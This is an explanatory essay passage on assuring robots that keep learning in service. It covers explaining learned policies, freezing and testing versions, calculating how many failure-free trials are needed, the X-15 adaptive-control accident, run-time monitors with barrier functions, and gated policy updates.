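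MIND was much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. With the π0.5 model in simulation, it gave a failing run a higher alarm score than a successful one 99.1% of the time. On a real robot, its best version detected 8 of 11 failures in a pot-and-stove task, with one false alarm. But its diagnosis identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with the OpenVLA model, and in 3 of 8 on the real stove task. In simulation, a mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well as the language model. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to MIND's limited vocabulary of concepts.

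Features' names can also mislead anyone who uses them to correct a robot. In π0.5, one feature was active when the arm was about to move in a certain direction, yet turning it up reduced such movements from 36% of steps to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues fitted two autoencoders to the same OpenVLA network from different starting points, and the two shared 81 to 83% of their named features. They regard this as stable, but nearly one named feature in five still depended on chance.

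Engineers would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever Robot C retrained, because an autoencoder fitted to version 92 may describe version 93 badly. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) calls it difficult to compare internal features across robot models, partly because the models are built differently. Comparing successive versions of Robot C should be easier because they share one design. Research on more basic questions is also recent. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how vision-language-action models internally process different changes to the wording of an instruction.

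### Does anyone need the explanation?

Explaining what a robot learned takes a lot of work, but it helps people use learning robots responsibly. One reason is accountability. After the technician's injury, the blame might lie with the maker, the employer who bought a bad batch of connectors, or nobody, and it is hard to decide without knowing why the arm tilted. Explanations also help engineers correct the fault. If they know that bright images caused the tilt, they can shade the socket. Otherwise, they can only restore an older version and hope it doesn't have the same problem.

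The third reason is legal assessment. A weapon may pass its tests by recognising either the tanks' shape or the grass they all stood on, and a lawyer judging its use in a city needs to know which. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both consider explainability important for such systems.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that soldiers need explainable AI as much as these bodies suggest. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI. The user of such a missile needs to know when it works, not why. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to list everything the weapon might meet, and would be either too long to use or incomplete.

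A person who supervises a weapon in combat has little time to read explanations, and short ones can mislead. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier produced two maps of the evidence in a photograph of a dog. One explained why the animal was a husky and the other why it was a flute, but the maps looked nearly identical. Wood also worries that armies will treat explanations as a formality and put poorly trained people in charge. He would rather have soldiers train closely with a particular system until they can predict its behaviour, as handlers do with animals in combat roles. He accepts that explanations are valuable to designers and to engineers who must find out why a system did something new and unwanted.

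Wood's argument requires people to be able to predict what a robot would do in given circumstances, but not which circumstances it will meet. Wood makes this distinction in reply to Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps unknown tunnels, whose exact actions nobody can foresee because nobody knows what it will find. In the notation a = π_θ(x), people don't have to know x in advance as long as they know which a would follow from it.

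That reply works for a fixed θ. Wood says in a footnote that he assumes systems don't learn in use, and acknowledges that learning in use can make them much more deeply unpredictable. A technician who has worked beside Robot C for a month has known 176 policies in succession, and her experience with the early ones may be out of date. The comparison with animals is more favourable to learning robots, since a dog also keeps learning and its handler keeps up by working with it every day, although a dog doesn't change its habits every hour. Familiarity might be enough for a robot that learned slowly and always with the same person, and an army could test this by regularly asking handlers to predict the robot's behaviour.

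Wood concedes that explanations have value before and after use, when engineers design or repair a system. That concession also matters more for a robot like Robot C, because a robot that retrains in service is still under development while people are using it. Somebody therefore has to look for faults throughout.

Requiring the maker of Robot C to explain every version would also be impractical. It would have to produce 176 explanations a month, and the diagnoses from MIND suggest that many of them would be wrong. A more realistic rule would require the maker to compare each new version with the last before the arm uses it, and to keep the records needed to explain a particular change later. Accountability would then depend less on interpreting the network. If an employer let Robot C retrain for a month without keeping those records and it injured someone, a court could hold the employer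 responsible for that decision, even if nobody ever found out why the arm tilted the connector.

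## What does suspending training and testing before fielding secure?

If Robot C's maker retrained the arm only in the workshop, nobody would have to compare 176 versions a month. The Zurich schema gives a medium grade for learning to a robot that has stopped training and passed a test, but it doesn't specify the test. Even a careful test provides evidence about only one version in one range of conditions. Gathering that evidence takes more trials than robot makers usually run, and much of it stops applying when the version or conditions change.

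### The procedure

Suppose Robot C has practised in the workshop for a month and its engineers are satisfied with it. They switch off the training software and make the parameter file read-only. They also list everything else that can change the robot arm's behaviour, such as stored demonstrations and calibration values. They either fix each item or test the arm with the different values that item may take.

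Next, the engineers identify the version, for example by computing a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The record should cover more than the network because, as *Physical AI* points out, a different control rate or length of observation history changes the system under test. For Robot C, they would also record the camera's position and the gripper model.

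They then write down the intended conditions, such as the connector types and the range of lighting, and test the arm in them. Simulation comes first because it is cheap and a simulated arm can't hurt anyone, but it is less useful as a substitute for real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates whether many simulated trials can make up for few real ones, which depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones and corrects the simulator's bias. The method saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the paired results correlate strongly, and none when they barely correlate.

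After the tests, the maker fields only that version. Each arm can compute its own hash when it starts and stay off if the hash doesn't match the tested version's. Any update goes through the same steps. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the safety argument for an update into three parts. The change itself must be adequate, the engineers must implement and deploy it correctly, and the infrastructure for making changes must be sound. A maker can fail on the second part by sending a good network to arms with a different gripper.

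### What a fixed version makes easier

Freezing Robot C gives its engineers a single network to test and explain, so their explanation of a tilt still applies when they finish it. If a customer's robot arm cracks a connector, they know at once which version to replay, although they can reproduce the movement exactly only if they have stored any random numbers the policy used.

Engineers can also pool observations of rare faults from identical arms. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 insertions would appear about twice a day across twenty arms, so the engineers could soon collect enough cases to study.

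But identical robots also have the same faults. If a new batch of connectors triggers one of them, all twenty arms may start cracking connectors on the same morning. Arms that had learned separately might not all fail together, though nobody could predict which ones would fail.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that Robot C cracks fewer than one connector in 1,000. If the arm fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test must be long enough that an arm with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

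0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The arm therefore needs 2,995 insertions without a failure, or about six working days. An engineer can quickly estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials. *Physical AI* shows that the exact formula gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50. If Robot C retrained every hour, each version would make about 60 insertions, and an hour without a failure would show only that the version failed less than about 5% of the time.

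| What the maker wants to show at 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| One frozen version, with no failures allowed | 2,995 |
| One frozen version, with one failure allowed from the start | About 4,740 |
| The same robot after an update that may change its behaviour | Another 2,995 |
| Twenty identical robots running one version | 2,995 in total, or 150 each |
| Twenty robots that have learned different things | 59,900, or 2,995 each |

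The trial count starts again after an update because the earlier trials were run on a different policy. An update that only compresses the log files might be exempt if the engineers can show that it doesn't affect timing or memory.

Even 59,900 trials, or 2,995 per robot, provide 95% confidence only for each robot separately. If all twenty robots had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. To keep that chance below 5%, the maker would need about 6,000 trials per robot.

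The test can also reject good robots. An arm that fails on average once in 10,000 insertions is ten times more reliable than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 insertions. Its maker will be tempted to run the test again, but a bad arm will also pass eventually if its maker repeats the test enough times. The buyer should therefore ask for the results of every run.

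Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten per task and warns that this leaves a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still leaves an 11% chance that the second is better. According to *Physical AI*, reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. A maker who tests an update twenty times therefore can't rule out that it is substantially worse than the version it replaces.

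Scoring each trial by degree rather than as a success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. If Robot C's engineers know how much force cracks a connector, they could record the peak force on each one and look for near misses.

### When the number is wrong

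The figure of 2,995 assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that someone notices every failure. Robot trials are often not independent, because they share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. If engineers run 100 sessions of 30 insertions, using a different box of connectors for each session, and each box is either entirely good or entirely bad, the 3,000 insertions count as only 100 independent trials. The buyer can then be confident only that fewer than about 3% fail.

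Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse this problem for nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. They find that in some cases a test without failures gives less confidence than one with a few failures, because a very long run of successes can be a sign that the trials keep repeating the same easy case. They also find that assessors need some confidence in a system before they test it. Without this initial confidence, favourable results will eventually make them less confident that the system is reliable enough.

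Earlier evidence can also shorten a test. Suppose reviewers know that an update to Robot C fails either once in 10,000 insertions or once in 1,000. If they consider the two rates equally likely, they need about 3,270 insertions without a failure to be 95% sure of the lower rate. If they are already 80% sure, they need about 1,730, and if they are 90% sure, about 830. They might reach 80% by running the old and updated versions on the same 100,000 recorded images and finding that the commands differ only for the new connector.

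A maker in a hurry has a reason to overstate that initial confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative methods that draw the most pessimistic conclusion the evidence allows. Other researchers have used such methods when evidence suggested that a new system was better than the old one. For Robot C, the recorded images would support a shorter test only if they covered the conditions in which the arm will work.

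### Frozen parameters, changing behaviour

Freezing Robot B's walking network gives engineers more time to study it but doesn't make it easier to understand. Robot B may also still respond differently to the same sensor readings, because some networks carry an internal state from one step to the next. With such a network, the same image can lead to different actions after a minute and after eight hours. If engineers test such a robot in ten-minute runs and its users leave it on all day, the tests miss most of the states it will be in. The engineers could test full working days, or reset the state every ten minutes.

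Stored memory can change a robot for much longer. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns from its failures while its parameters stay fixed. After a failed attempt, a second network compresses the recording into a list of numbers, called a context token, that influences the policy's next attempt. If the robot fails several times, it adds the tokens together. On a new workstation, it has to collect this context only once and can then keep using it.

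This is in-field learning, but comparing the parameters wouldn't reveal it, just as it wouldn't reveal the packing robot's stored demonstration. The record of a version therefore has to include any saved context, or the robot has to delete that context before each job. In research papers, "frozen" often refers only to the main policy, so a buyer should ask whether the rest of the robot is frozen too.

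### How frozen robots fail when conditions change

The experiments with context tokens also show how badly a frozen policy can perform when the robot's body no longer matches its training. The researchers gave real robot arms hidden faults that imitate wear or poor calibration. Each policy had up to six attempts per episode, and the episode counted as a success if any attempt succeeded.

| Condition | Frozen policy | With context from failed attempts |
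|---|---|---|
| Original hardware, four tasks | 88.8% | Not given |
| Movements offset from the commands, four tasks | 7.5% | 72.5% |
| Joint sensors with a false zero point, four tasks | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| First new workstation, ring assembly | 70% | 90% |
| Second new workstation, ring assembly | 10% | 50% |

The workstation results are the most worrying for a maker who wants to spread 2,995 trials over twenty robots, because they show that robots running the same software behave alike only if their hardware matches closely enough. The researchers added no faults there and only left the robots uncalibrated, but the same policy still fell from 95% on its original workstation to 10% on one of the new ones.

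Adaptation helped a great deal, but only after the robot had failed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes failed attempts are safe, which may not be true where a first mistake could do irreversible damage. A bomb-disposal robot can't use its first attempt to find out that its wrist is two degrees off. A technician could recalibrate the wrist before the mission, which takes time but returns the robot to the conditions its engineers tested.

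Changing the camera position causes similar problems. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six robot models averaged 95.42% success in simulation when the lighting changed, but only 58.26% when the camera moved. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot trained on several camera views attempted a task with headphones and a stand, using camera positions that were not in its training. It succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. A different training method raised this to 14.

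Better preparation can remove some of these failures without learning in the field. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) compares the widely used π0.5 model with one built to cope with different cameras. When the cameras moved to new positions in simulation, π0.5 lost 16 percentage points and the other model lost 0.81. A maker can therefore train for different camera positions before freezing the policy, but only if it anticipates that customers will mount cameras differently.

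More varied training isn't always enough. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a traffic-light detector trained on images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed lights and false alarms, was 0.85 on German test images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. Testing in Germany alone would have been very misleading. When the developers also gave the system a map of where to expect lights, it identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres.

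These figures don't show how often frozen robots fail in ordinary service, because researchers tend to choose changes that cause failures. *Warp* (2026), for instance, made a simulated cube 500 times heavier because smaller changes had comparatively little effect on the frozen policy.

### Frozen and adapting robots compared

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, compared frozen policies with adapting ones on both changed and unchanged robots. Their method, RoboAda, leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands. After each short series of movements, it works out what commands the original robot would have needed to move that way. If the robot has moved only half as far as it should, RoboAda sends larger commands. It also includes "no change" among the possible explanations, and weights each explanation by how well it predicts the next movements.

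In simulation, five frozen policies averaged 27.8% success under eleven hidden changes, such as weak joints, delays and heavy loads. With RoboAda they averaged 62.9%. For one of the policies, the researchers also tested seven other ways of adapting.

| Method | Success on changed robots | Success on an unchanged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |
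| AdaJEPA | 39.8% | 93.8% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| RMA-style | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| JEPA-TTT | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| ALRA | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

Six of the seven rival methods made an unchanged robot perform worse, although AdaJEPA's loss is too small to mean much. GrBAL did best of the seven on changed robots, where it gained 19.3 points over the frozen policy, but it lost 13.7 points on the unchanged one. It would therefore improve the average score only if the robot spent more than about 42% of its time in changed conditions. A well-maintained factory robot probably spends much less, so its owner would do better to leave it frozen.

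RoboAda lost no points in this comparison, and at most 4 with any of the five policies when nothing had changed. If that holds on real robots, the case for freezing robots that face wear and hidden loads becomes much weaker. But all the tests were in simulation, and RoboAda's designers implemented the rival methods. Success rates also treat all failures alike. An adapting arm that misses the basket less often but sometimes swings into a person would have a higher success rate than a frozen arm that misses more often by stopping short.

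### The operational cost of freezing

In war, opponents change their behaviour to defeat a robot, which seldom happens in a factory. West, Keene and colleagues argue in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* (*Australian Army Journal*) that robots locked into the configuration they deployed with will lose their advantage as opponents adapt. In one of their examples, US Marines evaded an AI surveillance system during an exercise by somersaulting, walking in single file and hiding under cardboard boxes. A frozen system would still be vulnerable to the same tricks the next day, as would every other copy of it.

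Their example from Ukraine is closer to ordinary combat. In mid-2022, Russian forces began using camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer technicians, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. West and colleagues report that the patch restored the drones' ability to find enemy positions, but give no detection rates from before or after. They also warn that improvised updates can bypass quality checks and leave drones with inconsistent configurations.

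This is a strong argument against freezing a robot for years, but it doesn't show that the robot should learn during a mission. West and colleagues call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". They want a system that can produce, validate and deploy an update in 24 to 72 hours, with limits agreed in advance and a local simulation for testing. The robots could stay frozen between updates.

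US policy also combined testing with fast updates. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, requires tests of any change made after the first operational evaluation, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Before fielding certain autonomous weapons, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These rules may have changed since then. A presidential memorandum from June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

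An update can be both fast and well tested only if each trial is short enough. Robot C makes about 60 insertions an hour, so one arm running continuously could complete 2,995 in just over two days. A walking robot on ten-minute missions would need about 500 hours. Seven robots could finish in 72 hours if they never stopped or failed, but that would leave no time for retraining. With hour-long missions, the army would need 42 robots, so it would have to rely on simulation, accept a higher failure rate or limit the update to a part that engineers can test separately.

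The drones' recognition software is such a part, because engineers can run it on thousands of recorded images in minutes. The images have to come from enough different flights, since a thousand pictures of one camouflaged truck are not a thousand independent trials. The engineers should also include images of civilian vehicles, to check whether the retrained model finds more camouflaged trucks because it classifies more of everything as a truck.

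In a rough example, an opponent changes its camouflage every 14 days. The drones are up to date for 11 of those days if an update takes three days, and never if it takes a month. A drone that learned the new pattern on board in one day would be up to date for 13 days, two more than with the fast update. For software that helps to choose targets, two extra days are too small a gain to justify using untested versions.

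The balance is different for a robot that no update can reach. If a survey robot deep in a mine damages a joint and loses its radio link, its frozen policy may be almost useless, and its owners may lose it anyway. Letting it adapt its movements then risks little, provided nobody is nearby. If people are trapped in the same tunnel, a wrong movement could bring down more rock, so stopping might be safer.

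Even with fast updates, soldiers are left with a version they know to be faulty between discovering that their drones are misled by the new camouflage and receiving the patch. A commander can keep the drones flying but have a person check every image, or can ground them for three days. Both options have drawbacks, so an army that freezes its robots needs to plan for this gap in advance.

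## Can a robot go on learning within tested limits?

Instead of freezing a robot, engineers can let it keep learning within limits. They can restrict what it can change, put a simple monitor between the learned policy and the motors, or test each update and return to the old version if the new one fails. The oldest evidence comes from aircraft, whose response to the controls changes so much with speed and altitude that one fixed setting may not suit a whole flight.

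### Adaptive control in flight

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded to a given error. The third, the X-15-3, had a system called the MH-96 that adjusted the gains automatically during flight. The MH-96 changed only a few numbers, so it was closer to Robot A's friction estimate than to Robot C's retraining.

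On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc about a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of a spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining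 oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The adaptive system therefore helped to make the accident fatal but didn't start it. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillation, and NASA (2015) adds that the oscillation kept the aircraft from recovering in pitch. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The fallback was for the pilot to disengage it when he switched to manual control. This would probably have prevented the oscillation, but Adams was overloaded, and the evidence suggests that he forgot.

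In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky concentrate on the controller, the MH-96. They reproduced the conditions behind its anomalous behaviour with detailed models of the controller and the aircraft, and they propose a design that they call provably correct. Such a proof is valuable, but it covers only the aircraft and faults that the model includes, so if it assumed a sound electrical supply, it would not have covered the arcing motor.

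NASA applied lessons from the X-15 to its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket keeps a conventional controller with fixed gains, and an adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded motion and weakens it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA chose an adaptation rule simple enough to predict and to relate to classical measures of stability. In 2013 it tested the rule on an F/A-18 over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. Jeb Orr, who worked on the accident review, thinks designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the X-15's limit cycle. He recommends combining simulation with mathematical analysis. This is practical for a short adaptation rule, but hardly so for ten million retrained parameters.

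NASA also flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight. In some tests, the software imitated a jammed stabilator, a movable tail surface (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). In others, engineers deliberately made the aircraft less stable in pitch (Bosworth, *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*). According to a NASA fact sheet, the engineers planned to try the software on a ground test bench first, and then to fly it only within a limited range of flight conditions.

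The F-15's network was tiny, with seven adjustable weights for pitch. According to Bosworth, these weights had fixed limits, and errors small enough to fall in "dead zones" caused no learning. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the earlier flights demonstrated a potential for better performance, and that the follow-on work aimed to improve the network. The flights are good evidence that a learning network can operate on a crewed aircraft under tight restrictions, but weaker evidence about damage that nobody thought to simulate.

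### Limiting what the robot can change

Limits like these are easy to work with when a network has only a few weights. Suppose each of seven weights must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 and multiplies an input between −1 and 1. The sum will then stay between −3.5 and 3.5, whatever the network learns. Engineers can test the aircraft with the output at both extremes. They should also test it with the output switching rapidly between them, because the X-15's control surfaces tore the aircraft apart without ever moving beyond their normal range.

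A limit has to restrict the dangerous error. Keeping Robot A's friction estimate between 0.1 and 0.8 would not have prevented its crash on wet clay, because its mistaken estimate was 0.7. A cap of 0.3 would have prevented it. Robot A could then lower its estimate below 0.3 but never raise it above, so at 5 m/s it would always allow at least 4.2 metres to stop. On dry tarmac it needs only 1.8 metres, so the cap would make it slow and overcautious there. An operator could raise the cap after a braking test on the day's terrain. On ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, even the capped vehicle would need about 12.7 metres and would have to discover this by braking.

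The same approach doesn't work for Robot C's ten million parameters, because nobody can test all the combinations that the limits would allow. Limiting the network's output makes more sense, as engineers can with Ankile and colleagues' small corrections to a frozen policy. To stop those corrections from adding up, a designer can also cap their running total, for example at 5 millimetres per attempt.

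A robot can also choose among settings selected before its mission. *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* (Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues, 2019) describes a small wheeled robot that had too many possible settings to search them all while working. Before the mission, machine learning estimated how the settings affected speed and energy use, and the software kept only the best compromises. The robot switched among these during the mission. For instance, if its battery ran low, it could choose a less accurate way of locating itself that used less power.

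Jamshidi and colleagues shortened the list of settings to make planning faster, but a short list is also easier to test. Engineers could fully test each of twenty settings before fielding the robot, which nobody could do for millions. They would also need to test the switches between settings. Such a robot adapts in use by switching settings but doesn't learn new ones, so it can't handle a problem that no setting on the list solves.

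Every limit has this kind of drawback. If Robot C's wrist slips by two degrees and its corrections may not exceed one degree, the arm will remain a degree off however long it practises. The robot can still report that it has reached its limit, and a technician can then repair the wrist. Without the limit, the arm might have compensated fully, and nobody would have noticed the loose joint.

### Monitors and barrier conditions

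A run-time monitor checks each action before the robot carries it out, without changing the learned policy. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes an established version called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance but not fully verified controller with a simpler, trusted one, and switches between them according to a monitored condition. For Robot C, the trusted controller might only open the gripper and withdraw the arm.

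The monitor needs a rule for when to intervene. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, a US Navy paper, mention control barrier functions as one way to guarantee that a learned controller stays within its specifications. The designer picks a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The monitor then permits only movements that satisfy

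dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people. Then h is the distance to the nearest person minus 1 metre. If α is 0.5 per second, the distance may not shrink faster than 0.5 × h per second.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2.0 m/s |
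| 3 m | 2 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If a newly trained policy commands 1.5 m/s at a distance of 3 metres, the monitor cuts the speed to 1.0 m/s and keeps reducing it as the robot gets closer. Even if the policy always commands full speed, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−0.5t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The calculation doesn't use the policy's parameters, so the same limits hold whatever the policy has learned.

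However, the limits hold only if the robot can obey them. If a person 3 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, and the rule lets the gap close at 1.0 m/s at most, the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s. At 1.5 metres it would have to reverse at 1.15 m/s, and if a wall were behind it, it would have no permitted movement left.

The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the limit, which requires a deceleration of α times its speed. At 5 m/s that is 2.5 metres per second squared, and wet clay with a friction coefficient of 0.3 allows about 2.9. At 7 m/s the robot would need 3.5, which is more than the clay allows. A designer could choose a smaller α, but shouldn't calculate it from Robot A's learned friction estimate, because any error in that estimate would then affect both the monitor and the software it is supposed to check. A fixed, pessimistic friction value would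 keep the two independent.

A sensor error can also let the robot get too close to a person. If the minimum distance is 1 metre and the distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too high, the robot will stop only 0.7 metres away. The designer can add the largest expected error to the minimum distance, but this won't help if the sensor fails to detect the person.

Qin and colleagues built a monitor for simulated robot arms and tested it with deliberately unsafe commands. On five single-arm tasks, it prevented at least 98% of the violations. But its settings placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and whenever the arm came near this zone, the monitor replaced the entire command with zeros. It did this on about 98% or more of the steps in those five tasks. The robots broke few rules because they hardly moved, and they completed no tasks.

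Most of these robots would have failed anyway, because four of the six tasks used untrained policies. Without the monitor, the robot succeeded only on the sixth task, which needed two arms, and in just 2% of episodes. On that task the monitor prevented 35% of violations, because it covered only one arm. It also had a check labelled as a force limit that did not measure force. An early evaluation missed the paralysis because it counted violations and blocked actions but not completed tasks. A buyer should ask for both the safety counts and the number of completed tasks, along with a list of what the monitor measures.

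The more basic objection is that a monitor enforces only limits that someone thought to specify and a sensor can check. Robot C's monitor might cap its pushing force at 12 newtons. If the arm learns to tilt a connector that cracks at 9 newtons when tilted, it can break the connector without exceeding the cap. The engineers may not think to add a rule about tilting until after the first accident.

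Monitors do make testing much easier, because the monitor and fallback stay frozen while the policy learns, so engineers don't have to repeat all of their tests after every update. They still have to check that the fallback can take over from any situation the learned policy gets the robot into. A walking robot can't just stop in mid-stride, for example, and a crouching routine that works at its old walking speed may make it fall at a new, faster one. Counting the monitor's interventions would help. If the policy has learned to operate so close to a limit that the monitor routinely intervenes, the robot is relying on an emergency measure in normal operation, and any weakness in that measure will matter more often.

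### Testing each update

Engineers can also let a robot learn a new version of its policy but keep the old one until the new one passes a test. Goodman and colleagues proposed such a system in 2023 for software that tracks aircraft on ships' decks. The system keeps a reserved and an active copy of each network's parameters, and only the active copy learns. If the active copy meets the safety and performance standards, it replaces a reserved copy that fails them or does worse. A supervisor must also approve the change, unless someone has switched this requirement off.

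The experiments used a much simpler setting than a ship's deck, with software that had to recognise handwritten digits as they gradually rotated. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees was 100% accurate at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% accurate at 90 to 120. Retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. It is hard to tell how fast is too fast, because the paper gives the quick change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20, a range that includes 10.

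The system also lacked the correct answers for the images it processed in use, so it could not measure its accuracy on them. It relied instead on confidence scores, which correlated with accuracy in these experiments. Robot C can measure its accuracy more easily because its camera can detect whether a connector went in.

Qin and colleagues used the simulated two-armed task to measure what a test before each update catches and how much overhead it adds. The test ran the old and retrained versions for 30 episodes each and rejected the retrained one if its average reward was more than 10% lower. The researchers damaged twelve candidates by adding random noise to their parameters, and the test rejected all twelve. They describe this result as close to guaranteed because they chose damage well above the threshold.

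The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that nobody had damaged. Some of these may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also do harm. The rate ranged from 0% in two of the four runs to 50% in another.

The researchers also tried accepting every update and reverting it if performance fell more than 15% below its recent median. This detector caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses occurred in the same run, so a maker who tested only that run would have concluded that the detector never worked. It also ignores smaller drops by design. Because it can react only after the robot has used the bad version, it works better as a backup to the gate than as a replacement for it.

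A tolerance in the gate can let small losses accumulate. If three successive updates each reduce the reward by 9%, all three are within the 10% limit, but the reward ends up about 25% lower than at the start. The maker can prevent this by comparing each candidate with the original tested version as well as the latest one.

Reverting also undoes less in a robot than in ordinary software, because it restores the old parameters but doesn't repair physical damage such as a cracked connector. Qin and colleagues point out that the environment may have changed since the old version last worked well. If Robot C's gripper has worn down since March, the March version may no longer suit it.

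### A robot that tests its own updates

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested updates on a physical robot arm. Their system, ROBO-COP, has two parts that learn. The orchestrator, built on a language model, writes short programs that call either scripted movements or a learned policy, and it records what worked. The policy starts as the π0.5 model and can be trained further.

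ROBO-COP gets its training data from its own attempts. It divides each attempt into skills, such as picking up a cup, and keeps a skill if two AI judges accept it, one using the program's records and the other using video. It can therefore keep a successful grasp even if the robot later drops the cup. A language model decides whether the data justify training. Each new candidate starts from the original π0.5 parameters and learns from all the data collected so far, so parameter changes don't accumulate from one update to the next.

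The robot then tries the candidate policy while continuing its assigned task, with the old policy and the scripted movements in reserve. It adopts the candidate only if the overall success rate is no more than 10 percentage points below the old policy's recent rate and skills from earlier updates have not dropped by more than 10 points. A language model must also confirm that the candidate itself performed the skills the training was meant to improve. Otherwise, the robot goes back to the old policy.

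The researchers compared ROBO-COP with a version that could update its notes but not its policy. On each of three physical tasks, both had 50 learning trials followed by 20 held-out tests.

| Task | ROBO-COP's decision | Success while learning, frozen policy | Success while learning, ROBO-COP | Held-out success, frozen policy | Held-out success, ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape, 40 seconds | Trained, then reverted | 46% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
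| Pot with a lid, 60 seconds | Trained and adopted | 32% | 38% | 35% | 70% |
| Mustard and carrots, 90 seconds | Did not train | 32% | 32% | 40% | 40% |

The update for the pot doubled the success rate. The candidate update for the cup and tape failed in several trials, but the robot lost very little by trying and rejecting it. For the mustard and carrots, the researchers also forced ROBO-COP to train and used the result without checking it. This version succeeded in only 20% of held-out tests, half the rate of the frozen policy.

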